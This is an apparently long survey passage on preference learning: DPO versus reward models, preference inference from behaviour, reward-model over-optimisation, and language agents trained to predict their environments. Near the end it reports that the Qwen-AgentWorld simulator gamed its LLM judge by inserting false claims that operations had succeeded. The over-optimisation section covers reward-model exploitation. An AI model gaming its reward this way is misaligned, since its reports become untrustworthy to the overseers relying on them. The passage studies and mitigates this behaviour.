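In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known form: it multiplies each response's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Solving for the reward gives

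$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each request}$$

The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other, so DPO can adjust the policy until its own probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred response ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The implied difference in score is $0.1 \times (\ln 10 + \ln 10) = 0.46$, which predicts that 61% of people would choose the preferred response.

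DPO trains only one network, and the policy doesn't have to generate responses during training. This saves computing and engineering work, but not labels, because DPO uses the same comparisons as a reward model. Which method needs less data depends on how much each one learns from a comparison.

### Why the detour can win

In principle, training a reward model first has no advantage over training the policy directly on people's comparisons. The reward model contains no information about their preferences beyond those comparisons, and the responses that the policy generates afterwards add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

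The reward model nevertheless did better in their experiments. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts by both routes, using the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm, DPO. The direct route applied DPO to the human comparisons. In the indirect route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether the team used all the comparisons or only a fraction of them. The reward model even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same human data.

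Swamy and colleagues think learning a reward model works better because what people want is often simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. In the warehouse, the reward is one line of code, while the policy is a table with 100 rows. A few comparisons between whole trips may be enough to show that reaching the door is good and hitting a wall is bad. Learning the policy directly requires comparisons that show which way to go from every square. Reinforcement learning can work out those directions from the reward, using computation instead of labels.

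If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing one. When the team had the model write two-word summaries, the indirect route's lead shrank to about one percentage point. When they scored summaries by how many words matched a human-written reference, the lead disappeared, because anyone who knows the reference well enough to grade by it could write it out.

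In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this explanation. They agree that the scores implied by DPO usually rank responses less accurately than an ordinary reward model's scores, as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) had found with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. But they prove that a DPO model can judge responses correctly without being able to produce correct ones, so the difficulty of producing them needn't make its judgments less accurate.

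They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such trips are easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. The DPO model never produced a valid trip, yet it told valid trips from invalid ones on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model.

Razin and colleagues instead blame DPO's reliance on particular words. A DPO model raises a response's score by making its exact words more likely, which may not raise the score of a paraphrase and can even lower it. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal summary of the whole response, which can be similar for two paraphrases. In tests with six language models, DPO's scores were less accurate than those of ordinary reward models when the team paraphrased or translated the responses, but as accurate or more so when the subject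 changed from general requests to mathematics or code.

Both explanations may be partly right. In the two tests where Swamy and colleagues saw the advantage disappear, exact wording mattered more than usual, so a method that relies on particular words would have lost little there. Neither experiment separates the two causes.

### When each method should win

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when comparisons are unlimited but one of the networks lacks the capacity its task requires.

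| | Reward model can represent what people want | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
| Policy network cannot | The reward model does at least as well | Either can win |

Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, matched the table. The indirect route did better than DPO when the team froze half the policy's layers but gave it a perfect reward, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead. So a developer with a poor reward model and a capable policy has good reason to train directly.

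With limited comparisons, the policy has the harder target. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy has to choose the first word well, which means allowing for everything that might follow it. Shi and colleagues construct a task where a score depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of a response. The squared error after $n$ comparisons is then of the order of

$$\frac{k \ln d}{n} \;\text{ for a reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}$$

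Earlier research that they cite found that 4.2% to 7.5% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. With 1,000 features, DPO would then need about two to three and a half times as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. But achieving the reward model's rate requires searching every possible set of $k$ features, which is impractical. The error bound for a practical method shrinks only with the square root of $n$, and it is weaker than DPO's once $n$ passes roughly $d^2$. The proof therefore shows that a saving is possible, but not that developers get it. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Shi and colleagues trained on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Ordinary reward models were more accurate than DPO's implied scores when comparisons were scarce.

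### Learning preferences from public votes

The web contains many judgements that people made for their own reasons. Readers vote for answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism. Askell and colleagues turned such judgements into comparisons and trained a language model on them before fine-tuning it on the judgements they wanted it to learn. They tested this *preference pretraining* on summaries, everyday reasoning and ethical questions, with 500 and 5,000 comparisons for fine-tuning. With the same number of fine-tuning comparisons, the largest models were considerably more accurate if they had received this extra training.

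This can save at most the price of the comparisons it replaces. At $1 each, 5,000 comparisons cost $5,000, but if lawyers make them at $50 each, they cost $250,000.

*WorldPM* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, repeated the idea with about 15 million comparisons from public forums and models of up to 72 billion parameters. Buying that many comparisons from annotators at $1 each would have cost $15 million. When the team then fine-tuned the models on sets of 7,000 to 800,000 human comparisons, the pretraining improved results by more than 5% on many tests. Larger models trained on more data got steadily better at spotting deliberately misleading responses, and the largest ones improved on questions with a definite answer. Scale brought no consistent improvement on subjective tests of which response people like more.

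That is a serious limitation, because developers need people most for their taste. A forum vote also mixes several judgements, since a reader may vote for an answer because it is correct or funny, or because it was posted first. More votes make the average clearer, but you can't tell from them which of these reasons a particular developer cares about.

Demonstrations are another source of preferences. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, fit a reward model to demonstrations alone by raising the scores of the expert's responses and lowering those of the policy's own, much as SAILOR did for simulated robots. They alternate between updating the reward model and the policy. With models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, this compared favourably with plain imitation and with SPIN, which turns the same demonstrations into comparisons for DPO. This is further evidence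 that a separate reward model can make better use of the same data, although the team was testing its own method.

### What behaviour can't show

All these methods use people's behaviour to infer what they want. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that behaviour alone can't determine this, because any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero. The problem gets worse when people make mistakes.

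Suppose a worker can drive past the office or take a quieter route, and drives past the office 80% of the time. A common assumption is that the worker chooses the office route with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,\Delta}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much more the worker values the office route, and $c$ is how reliably the worker acts on that difference. The data give only their product, $c\,\Delta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

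| Assumption about the worker | $c$ | Inferred value of the office route over the quiet one |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.39 |
| Careless | 0.1 | 13.9 |
| Tends to do the opposite of what they want | −1 | −1.39 |
| Drives by habit | None | Could be anything |

A million more trips would make the 80% more precise, but the column on the right would stay the same.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest explanation of the worker's behaviour is not enough to infer what the worker wants. The worker might want exactly what the worker does and never make a mistake, or might want the opposite and always get it wrong. Both explanations are at least about as simple as the true one, so ruling them out requires outside knowledge about how people err. Joar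 Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that even slightly wrong assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Comparisons don't remove the problem, because the Bradley–Terry model sets $c$ to 1. This is harmless if people are equally reliable on every question, since a wrong $c$ scales all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. But suppose 90% of the staff prefer a fast trip to a slow one, while only 60% prefer a clear fire exit to a blocked one, because many of them don't notice the exit in the clip. The fitted scores differ by 2.2 for speed and 0.4 for the exit, so a policy trained on them would block the exit to save time.

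DPO uses the same formula, so it has the same flaw. Behaviour cloning doesn't infer preferences, but it copies people's errors along with the rest of their behaviour.

### Separating goals from beliefs

People often choose badly because they are wrong about the world, even though their goals are clear. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how to learn their goals without also learning their false beliefs, under fairly mild assumptions.

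In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure as quickly as possible. One clip shows a single move to the left, away from the treasure, and another shows two moves towards it. If each move subtracts one point, the clips score −1 and −2, so the usual reward-learning formula predicts people will prefer the single move in the wrong direction. Most people would choose the two moves towards the treasure because they think about what happens after the clip ends. But someone who believes the left edge leads round to the right edge might choose the single move.

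Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip of $T$ moves by adding the person's own estimate $V$ of what will follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Suppose the treasure is eight moves from the end of the first clip and four moves from the end of the second. A well-informed person scores the clips at −1 − 8 = −9 and −2 − 4 = −6, and picks the second. A person who thinks the left edge is one move from the treasure scores the first clip at −1 − 1 = −2 and picks it instead. Training fits $r$ and $V$ together, so the false belief ends up in $V$. The developer can then discard $V$ and plan with $r$ and an accurate world model. A policy trained directly on the mistaken person's choices would learn to go left.

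They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who had the same goal, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward from both. Bringing the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons, which would cost $15,000 at $1 each, even for a grid this small. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the two estimates of the future then cancel.

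The simulated people followed the formula exactly, which real people won't. Using the wrong formula can make a robot behave badly, as another example in the paper shows. A robot in a good state loses a tiny fraction of a point if it stays and nothing if it leaves for a bad state, where it loses a full point on every move. A person who judges only the next move will prefer leaving. If the software treats that preference as a judgement about the future too, it will rate leaving as the better plan and send the robot to the bad state.

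### Asking about imagined outcomes

A world model can also reduce the need for feedback by producing clips for people to judge. Without one, people can judge only what the robot has already done, which tends to be mostly repetitive, and judging another routine trip adds little information. With clips, people can also judge harmful behavior, such as blocking a fire exit, without the robot having to do it.

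Siddharth Reddy and colleagues tried this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). Their method, ReQueST, first trains a world model on existing recordings. It then searches for informative clips of imagined behaviour, such as clips that several reward models score very differently, or clips with an unusually high predicted score, which may reveal that the reward model is wrong. A person scores the clips, and the reward model trains on those scores. In tests on a navigation task and a car-racing game, with simulated users giving the feedback, the resulting reward models carried over to new conditions better than those from earlier methods.

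Matthew Rahtz and colleagues repeated the test with human contractors in 2022, in a three-dimensional world where an agent collected objects. They trained the world model on safe human play. Their agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent has to make dangerous mistakes to learn from them.

If an imagined clip from the world model shows something impossible, the person's judgement of what it shows is still correct, so the error mainly wastes a question. Leaving out something that matters, such as the fire exit, is more serious because then nobody is asked about it.

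Even good questions carry a penalty, and an agent also has to spend time learning how the world works. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies how to balance the two in a deliberately small problem. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, each with an unknown chance of producing one of two outcomes. It also doesn't know how much a person likes each outcome. An ordinary action receives a score between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. The agent can instead ask the person about an action, which subtracts one point.

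The obvious strategies fail. If the agent keeps asking at a fixed rate, it loses points on questions forever, even when it has little left to learn. If it explores for a fixed period and then stops, it will sometimes settle on the wrong action and never find out. An agent that uses Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best, never asks, because giving up a point to ask a question is never the best action in itself. It therefore learns nothing about what the person wants and keeps choosing at random.

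The strategy that works weighs the expected loss of each step against what the agent will learn from it. At every step it chooses how to act by minimising

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss compared with the best action})^2}{\text{information gained about the world and the person}}$$

The agent asks many questions at first and fewer as it becomes more certain. In a test with 16 actions, its total loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so running it 100 times as long made the total loss about ten times as large. Agents that first explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps still failed to find the best action in a significant share of runs, and their losses kept growing in proportion to time. The test is far simpler than anything a real robot faces, but it suggests that timing the questions well can matter as much as the penalty for asking them. It also shows why it helps to track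 uncertainty about the world and about people separately. The agent can then avoid questions about outcomes it can't bring about, which are worthless however uncertain the answers are.

### Optimising a reward model too hard

A reward model is most reliable on behaviour like the examples people judged. Training a policy to score well on it can therefore lead to model exploitation, as planning with a world model can. Researchers usually call this *over-optimisation* when it happens with a reward model.

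In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when responses are optimised against a learned reward model. Collecting human opinions on every response would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the human. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, then optimised responses against the smaller models. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose at first and then fell.

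The simplest way to optimise is to generate $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the original policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The table uses made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

| Responses to choose from | Distance $d$ | True score, compared with an average response |
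|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

With these values, a developer should pick the best of about 150 responses, and picking the best of 24 million is no better than picking one at random. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the score fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The number of labels a developer needs therefore depends on how hard they will optimise the policy as well as on the task.

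The usual remedy is the penalty for moving away from the original policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked much like stopping training early, and it didn't give a better true score at the same distance from the original policy. Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a response only if all of them score it highly. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because reward models trained on the same comparisons often make the same errors.

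Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses addresses the cause more directly. Anthropic did this about once a week for an early assistant it described in 2022. But it requires some of the work that the reward model was supposed to save. For tasks such as programming, developers can use automatic graders instead, though these can have loopholes too.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that policies trained with DPO and similar methods also improve and then deteriorate as they move away from the original policy, often before training has completed one pass through the comparisons.

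DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two judged responses change relative to each other. Suppose both start at 30%, and training lowers the preferred response to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The loss has fallen, because the preferred response is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But their combined probability has also fallen, from 60% to 22%, and the other 38 percentage points have gone to responses that nobody judged.

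Yuda Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for this reason, methods like DPO need comparisons with broader coverage than methods that sample from the policy during training do. Sampling lets a developer measure how far the policy has drifted and penalise that drift. But according to Swamy and colleagues, adding this penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap with methods that use a reward model.

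## Language agents trained to predict their environment

A language model learns about both the world and human behaviour before anyone turns it into an agent. For example, to predict each word of a forum post about fixing a frozen printer by restarting it, a network has to learn what people try when a printer freezes, as a policy would, and what happens when they try it, as a world model would. Developers then train the network on demonstrations and rewards, usually training it only on the words the agent produces. Several teams have gone back to also training it to predict the results of the agent's actions. This has usually made agents better and can reduce the need for demonstrations, but it saves little human labour on tasks where a program can check the answer.

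The extra training data come free with every attempt. Wolfe, in *Agentic World Models*, explains that most language agents receive one reward for a whole attempt. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the agent tries the same task several times, and training compares the rewards $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the agent's words more likely in attempts with a positive $A_i$ and less likely in attempts with a negative one. If all eight attempts at a task fail, none is better or worse than the average, so the agent learns nothing from them. Yet those attempts contain pages of error messages and test results that show how the computer responded.

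### Learning from attempts nobody scored

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, used such responses to help an agent learn more from a set of demonstrations. At each state $s_i$ in a demonstration, the agent proposes several actions that the expert didn't take. Software carries out each action $a_i^j$ and records the resulting state $s_i^j$, but no score. On a flight-booking site, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

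Training then has two stages. The network first learns to predict the results of actions, including the expert's, by minimising

$$-\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

The same network then learns to imitate the expert by ordinary behaviour cloning. When deployed, it never uses its predictions to compare actions.

The team also tested a second method, called self-reflection. The language model compares the results of the expert's action and the alternatives, then writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. For example, it might explain that a red shirt is the right colour but, at $30, exceeds the customer's $20 limit. The agent then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

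The table shows results for Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is a success rate, except on SearchQA, where the figure measures how closely the answers match.

| Test | Imitation alone | Prediction, then imitation | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
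| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (a simulated shop) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Prediction added 5.3 points on average, and self-reflection added 7.3. Both methods also beat imitation on every test with two other small models. Prediction helped most in the shopping task, where pages respond predictably, while self-reflection helped most in travel planning, where the agent mainly made reasoning mistakes.

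The methods also needed fewer expert demonstrations. They beat imitation of the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half on ALFWorld. The agent's own attempts can outnumber the expert's actions by up to ten to one, so training on an eighth of the demonstrations can involve about 1.4 times as many recorded actions as the full set, even though the expert supplies only an eighth as many.

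This exchange depends on the agent being able to return to each state in a demonstration and try a different action. That is easy in a copy of a shopping site. On a live site, the agent might have to cancel a real order first, and a robot would need someone to put the objects back.

Another comparison suggests that seeing the results of the actions is itself useful. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train the agent to prefer the expert's actions to the same alternatives, without showing it what the alternatives led to. DPO reached 53.1% on WebShop, compared with 58.6% for prediction, and its training collapsed soon after. When the team added reinforcement learning on three of the tests, the agents that had learned from their own attempts still finished ahead of those that had only imitated, though in some cases their lead narrowed.

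### Predicting what a program will do

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team tried prediction on a much larger scale in *CWM* (2025). CWM (Code World Model) is a language model with 32 billion parameters. Part of its training data came from running more than 120 million Python functions and recording the values of their variables after each line. If a line adds a price of 3 to a total of 5, the line is the action and the new total of 8 is part of the observation. A computer can produce these records without human labels.

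The team also recorded 3 million attempts by language-model agents to fix software bugs. Some bugs came from real reports, and the team created others by, for example, deleting a line from a working program. The team kept the failed attempts because they also show how a computer responds to commands.

To measure what each kind of data contributed, the researchers trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters. They tested whether the models could predict a function's output and whether they could fix real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems.

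| Extra training data | Output predicted correctly | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Past code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution records | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus agents' attempts | 74.5% | 22.1% |

The execution records made the model far better at predicting what code does but no better at fixing it, probably because fixing a bug in a large program also requires finding it, and knowing how one function behaves may not help much with that. This resembles the results of the simulator studies, where better predictions often didn't produce better plans.

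The agents' attempts helped, but the gain of 3.7 points is about 18 more bugs out of 500, which could be partly chance. The model learned to predict both the agents' commands and the computer's responses. The agents ran on larger language models, so some of the gain may come from imitating them. Separating the two effects would require training one model on the commands alone and another on the responses alone.

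### Adding prediction to reinforcement learning

A cleaner test is to leave reinforcement learning unchanged and add a reward-free prediction target. Wolfe describes a method called ECHO that does this for agents that type commands into a computer terminal. It minimises

$$L_{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{Z}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(o_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

The first term uses rewards to train the agent's own words. The second trains the network to predict the words $o_t$ that the terminal prints, where $Z$ is the number of those words and $\lambda$ sets the weight of prediction. The network already calculates the probabilities of these words during ordinary training, so ECHO needs no extra attempts and almost no extra computation.

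Agents with 8 billion parameters trained with ECHO reached ordinary GRPO's best score in 1.5 to 2.3 times fewer training steps. ECHO also doubled the success rates of the Qwen3 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder test. On tasks like those in training, an agent trained with ECHO and no demonstrations did about as well as one that had started with about 15,000 expert demonstrations. On Terminal-Bench, ECHO recovered only about half the benefit of those demonstrations.

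The weight on prediction has to be small, between 0.01 and 0.05, because a much larger weight can make the agent drift towards commands whose output is easy to predict, whether or not they help with the task. Agents trained on prediction alone, without rewards, sometimes improved on familiar tasks, but on hard, unfamiliar ones they mostly learned to predict the results of their own failed commands and stopped improving.

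Wolfe also covers *True Agents Model the World*, which found that some observations are poor training targets. Predicting the output of programs in Forth, a little-used language, made learning faster, but training collapsed after about 500 steps. Predicting web pages helped at first, but the network began to overfit after a single pass through the tasks, probably because it was memorising the pages. Training on Forth also made the agent better at web search but worse at tasks with many different tools.

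A third method, PaW, gives prediction more weight on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds, and it helped most when rewards were rare. On WebShop, an agent trained with ordinary GRPO almost never earned a reward and stopped improving. The agent trained with PaW kept learning how the shop worked until it began to complete purchases, and it could then learn from the rewards.

### Practising in a simulated computer

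All these agents still had to act in real software or a copy of it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* replaces the software with a language model that predicts its responses. It covers seven kinds of environment, including web search, terminals and phone screens, and represents the screens as text. An agent can practise on the predicted responses, which is a text-based form of imagination training.

According to Wolfe, search agents that practised in the simulator, without any real searches, did as well as or better than agents trained with a real search engine. The simulator also improved agents in about 4,000 simulated environments of a kind missing from its training data. Agents did not improve when an ordinary language model was used as the simulator.

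But the simulator learned from more than 10 million recordings of real interactions. If a developer trained an agent on one task in each of the 4,000 environments, with the 64 attempts per task that Mechanize assumes, the training run would take 256,000 attempts. The simulator would have to replace about 40 such runs to save as many interactions as it used. It is easier to justify for a developer who already has the recordings, and some of Qwen's came from public logs and earlier projects.

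The Qwen team says the main reason to build the simulator is control, not cost. A developer can tell it to simulate a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, so that an installation downloads normally and then fails. It can also simulate a search tool that returns only part of an answer, which forces the agent to look further. Wolfe reports that such deliberate difficulties were necessary for a worthwhile improvement. Someone still has to decide which difficulties the agent should practise.

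The simulator was weakest on factual accuracy throughout its reinforcement learning. It can produce a search result in the right format with the wrong content. For the search data, the team therefore gave the simulator the correct answer to each question and instructed it not to reveal the answer. This required questions with known answers.

The simulator also learned to exploit its reward. Another language model judged its predictions, and the simulator began adding phrases saying that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct. An agent that practised with such a simulator might learn that careless actions work. The team reduced the problem by checking some predictions with programs and by instructing the judge to require exact matches wherever a response should be fully predictable.

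### Reading the world model instead of learning it

Sometimes an environment's rules are already written down. The source code of a warehouse simulator might set a 10% chance that an eastward move from square 45 fails. A robot would need many trials to estimate that probability, but a programmer could read it in seconds.

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6 Astra, read an environment's source code and write a program that chooses actions. They call the source code a *readable world model*. Codex could test the program, study its failures and revise it. The finished program received the same observations as a trained policy and ran without the language model.

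The programs beat the model-free agents in 15 of 16 games and control tasks, usually after far less practice. The table shows the average number of steps each method took to reach a set score.

| Task | Model-free agent | Agent with a learned world model | Program written by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a locked door in a grid | Never reached it | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| A StarCraft battle, three units against five | 1,617,569 | 1,821,847 | 19,409 |
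| Landing a spacecraft, no wind | 2,133,333 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walking on two legs | 633,333 | 2,166,667 | 529,773 |

The saving was small for walking, which needs precise timing and balance, and the approach was also weak on other tasks that require fine control. When it learned from fixed recordings of simulated animals and robots in motion, it averaged 59.9 points, compared with 80.6 for CQL, a model-free method. On BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid, Codex's programs succeeded every time without any demonstrations, while the best conventional method averaged 65.3% with the full set.

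The team also tested how little data the approach needs, using recordings of a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah. Codex received 1% of them, or 10 runs totaling 10,000 steps.

| Method | Score with 1% of the recordings | Score with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 25.5 | 42.5 |
| CQL | 40.9 | 49.1 |
| Program written by Codex | 41.0 | 42.7 |

With 1% of the data, the program matched the average score in the recordings, 40.9, but CQL did as well without reading any source code. With all the data, CQL was clearly better. The program used a standard statistical method to predict the recorded action in each state, which is a form of behaviour cloning, and did not plan with the rules it had read. The test shows that Codex picked a better method for ten recordings than the usual neural network. This is useful but provides little evidence about world models.

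Codex also started with a great deal of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 online tasks, giving it only a description of each task and its controls instead of the source code. Codex did better with the source code on eight tasks, worse on three and equally well on five.

| Group of tasks | Model-free agents | Codex without source code | Codex with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battles, win rate | 42.7% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
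| Grid navigation, success rate | 28.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple teamwork, average return | −69.7 | −36.7 | −36.5 |
| Landing and walking, average return | 122.4 | 195.0 | 212.4 |

Without the source code, Codex still achieved between 81% and 100% of its improvement over the model-free agents. Most of the saving in data therefore came from what it had already learned about programming, control and games. It may also have learned about these tasks in training, since they are public benchmarks that researchers have discussed online for years, and withholding the source code doesn't remove that knowledge. Newly invented games would be a better test.

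The source code was much more useful in a simulated kitchen where Codex had only recordings to learn from. On the dataset with few complete successes, its score rose from 40.9 to 96.2 when it could read the code. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had finished a task, but not whether that task involved the kettle or the burner. Codex could use the code to tell the tasks apart and sort the recordings by task.

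The step counts don't include the data used to train GPT-6 Astra, the computation Codex used or the work of writing the simulator. Much of that already exists for a game or other software. But a real kitchen has no source code, and a program that relies on a simulator's rules may fail wherever the kitchen differs from them.

### When a program can check the result

The strongest objection to training language agents as world models is that the agents can improve so much without it. Wolfe credits reinforcement learning with a key role in language agents' progress, and most of these agents learn from whether they completed the task. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check this very easily.

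After training CWM on predictions, for example, the team gave it 81,000 programming problems, 278,000 mathematics problems and 12,600 software tasks. Programs compared its mathematical answers with known solutions and ran tests on its code. At the $200 to $2,000 that developers quote per task, the software tasks alone would have cost $2.5 million to $25 million, but the team built most of them automatically from public code and bug reports.

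Reinforcement learning also seems to have made a larger difference than the prediction data. At first, the model fixed almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified because it kept making formatting mistakes. Repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, followed by training on its own best attempts, raised the share it fixed to 43%, and the final round raised it to 53.9%. In the smaller models, the prediction data had added only a few points. However, the team didn't run the same reinforcement learning on a model without that data, so the results don't show how much that data helped.

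For code, a world model can save few human labels, because automatic tests already replace most of them. It also saves little on interaction, because the real environment is a computer. The finished CWM correctly predicts the output of short functions 94.3% of the time, but running a function is quick and gives the actual output. In mathematics, a checker needs only the final answer, and there may be no environment to predict. Learning to predict can still reduce computing by speeding up training, and it lets the agent learn from problems it almost never solves.

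The argument for training agents to predict their environment is stronger when checks on their success are unreliable. "Agent Learning via Early Experience" points out that a website may accept a form without revealing whether the agent filled in every field correctly. Predicting the next page can teach the agent how the form works, but someone still has to specify what the customer wanted entered.

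Learning from practice can take a long time even when success is easy to measure, because results may arrive slowly. An agent that runs advertising campaigns might wait a month to learn how many people bought the product, and 64 attempts would require 64 real campaigns. An accurate simulator of customers could replace many of these campaigns, but the developer would still need to run some to check its predictions. Sales figures wouldn't show whether an advertisement was misleading, so people would have to judge that separately.

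## How developers and safety researchers choose what to train

Few organisations give the difficulty of collecting data as their main reason for choosing what to train. Companies that favour world models talk more about understanding the physical world, and safety researchers talk more about keeping an agent's knowledge separate from its goals. But the difficulty of collecting data does matter to the safety debate, because if observations are much easier to collect than human judgements, developers may build agents that know a great deal about the world and too little about what people want.

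### What the companies say

LeCun is now working on world models at AMI Labs, a company he co-founded after leaving Meta. AMI says on its website that its models will predict abstract representations of sensor data, and that agents will use them to plan actions within safety guardrails. It reasons that much of what a camera records is unpredictable, so a network that tries to generate all of it works badly. AMI makes no argument there about how much data its approach needs, and it reports no results. The best evidence for the approach is still V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on at Meta. It needed only 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple tasks.

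In *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), World Labs, co-founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, calls robot experience expensive because every attempt uses hardware time and someone has to reset the objects afterwards. The company argues that even internet-scale video fails to cover the physical properties, robot bodies and failures that a robot has to cope with. It instead reconstructs a real task as a simulation, varies the objects, lighting and physics, and trains a policy inside the simulation. This approach still trains the robot's policy directly, using the world model to provide practice.

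The company says its robots learned complex manipulation with "zero real-world training data". This claim is about the policy, and building each simulation still requires engineers to record the robot, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. The amount of data saved therefore depends on how much practice one set of recordings can provide. The company published these results itself, a week after SceniX, the firm that developed the method, joined it.

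General Intuition trains models on clips of computer games that include the player's actions. Pim De Witte of General Intuition makes the company's case in *World Models: Computing the Uncomputable*, an essay he co-wrote with the newsletter Not Boring. The essay's main argument is about computation. A conventional simulator of a football crowd has to calculate what each fan does, and 50,000 fans form about 1.25 billion pairs who might affect each other. A neural network does the same amount of computation per frame no matter how full the stadium is, but its predictions aren't guaranteed to be equally accurate for a full stadium and an empty one.

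De Witte also argues that a model must predict the results of actions to count as a world model. The requirement is sound, but it suits a company whose clips have action labels. In the Minecraft experiments, 100 hours of labels gave most of the benefit of 2,541 hours, so a very large labelled collection may be worth less than his argument implies.

All these companies have a financial reason to say that today's methods aren't enough. The Not Boring essay puts General Intuition's first funding round at $133.7 million, AMI's at $1.03 billion and World Labs' at $1 billion. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that LeCun was seeking a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion for AMI before it had launched. His views are older than the company, though. In a Paris talk from his time at Meta, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn world models from sensory input and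 plan with them.

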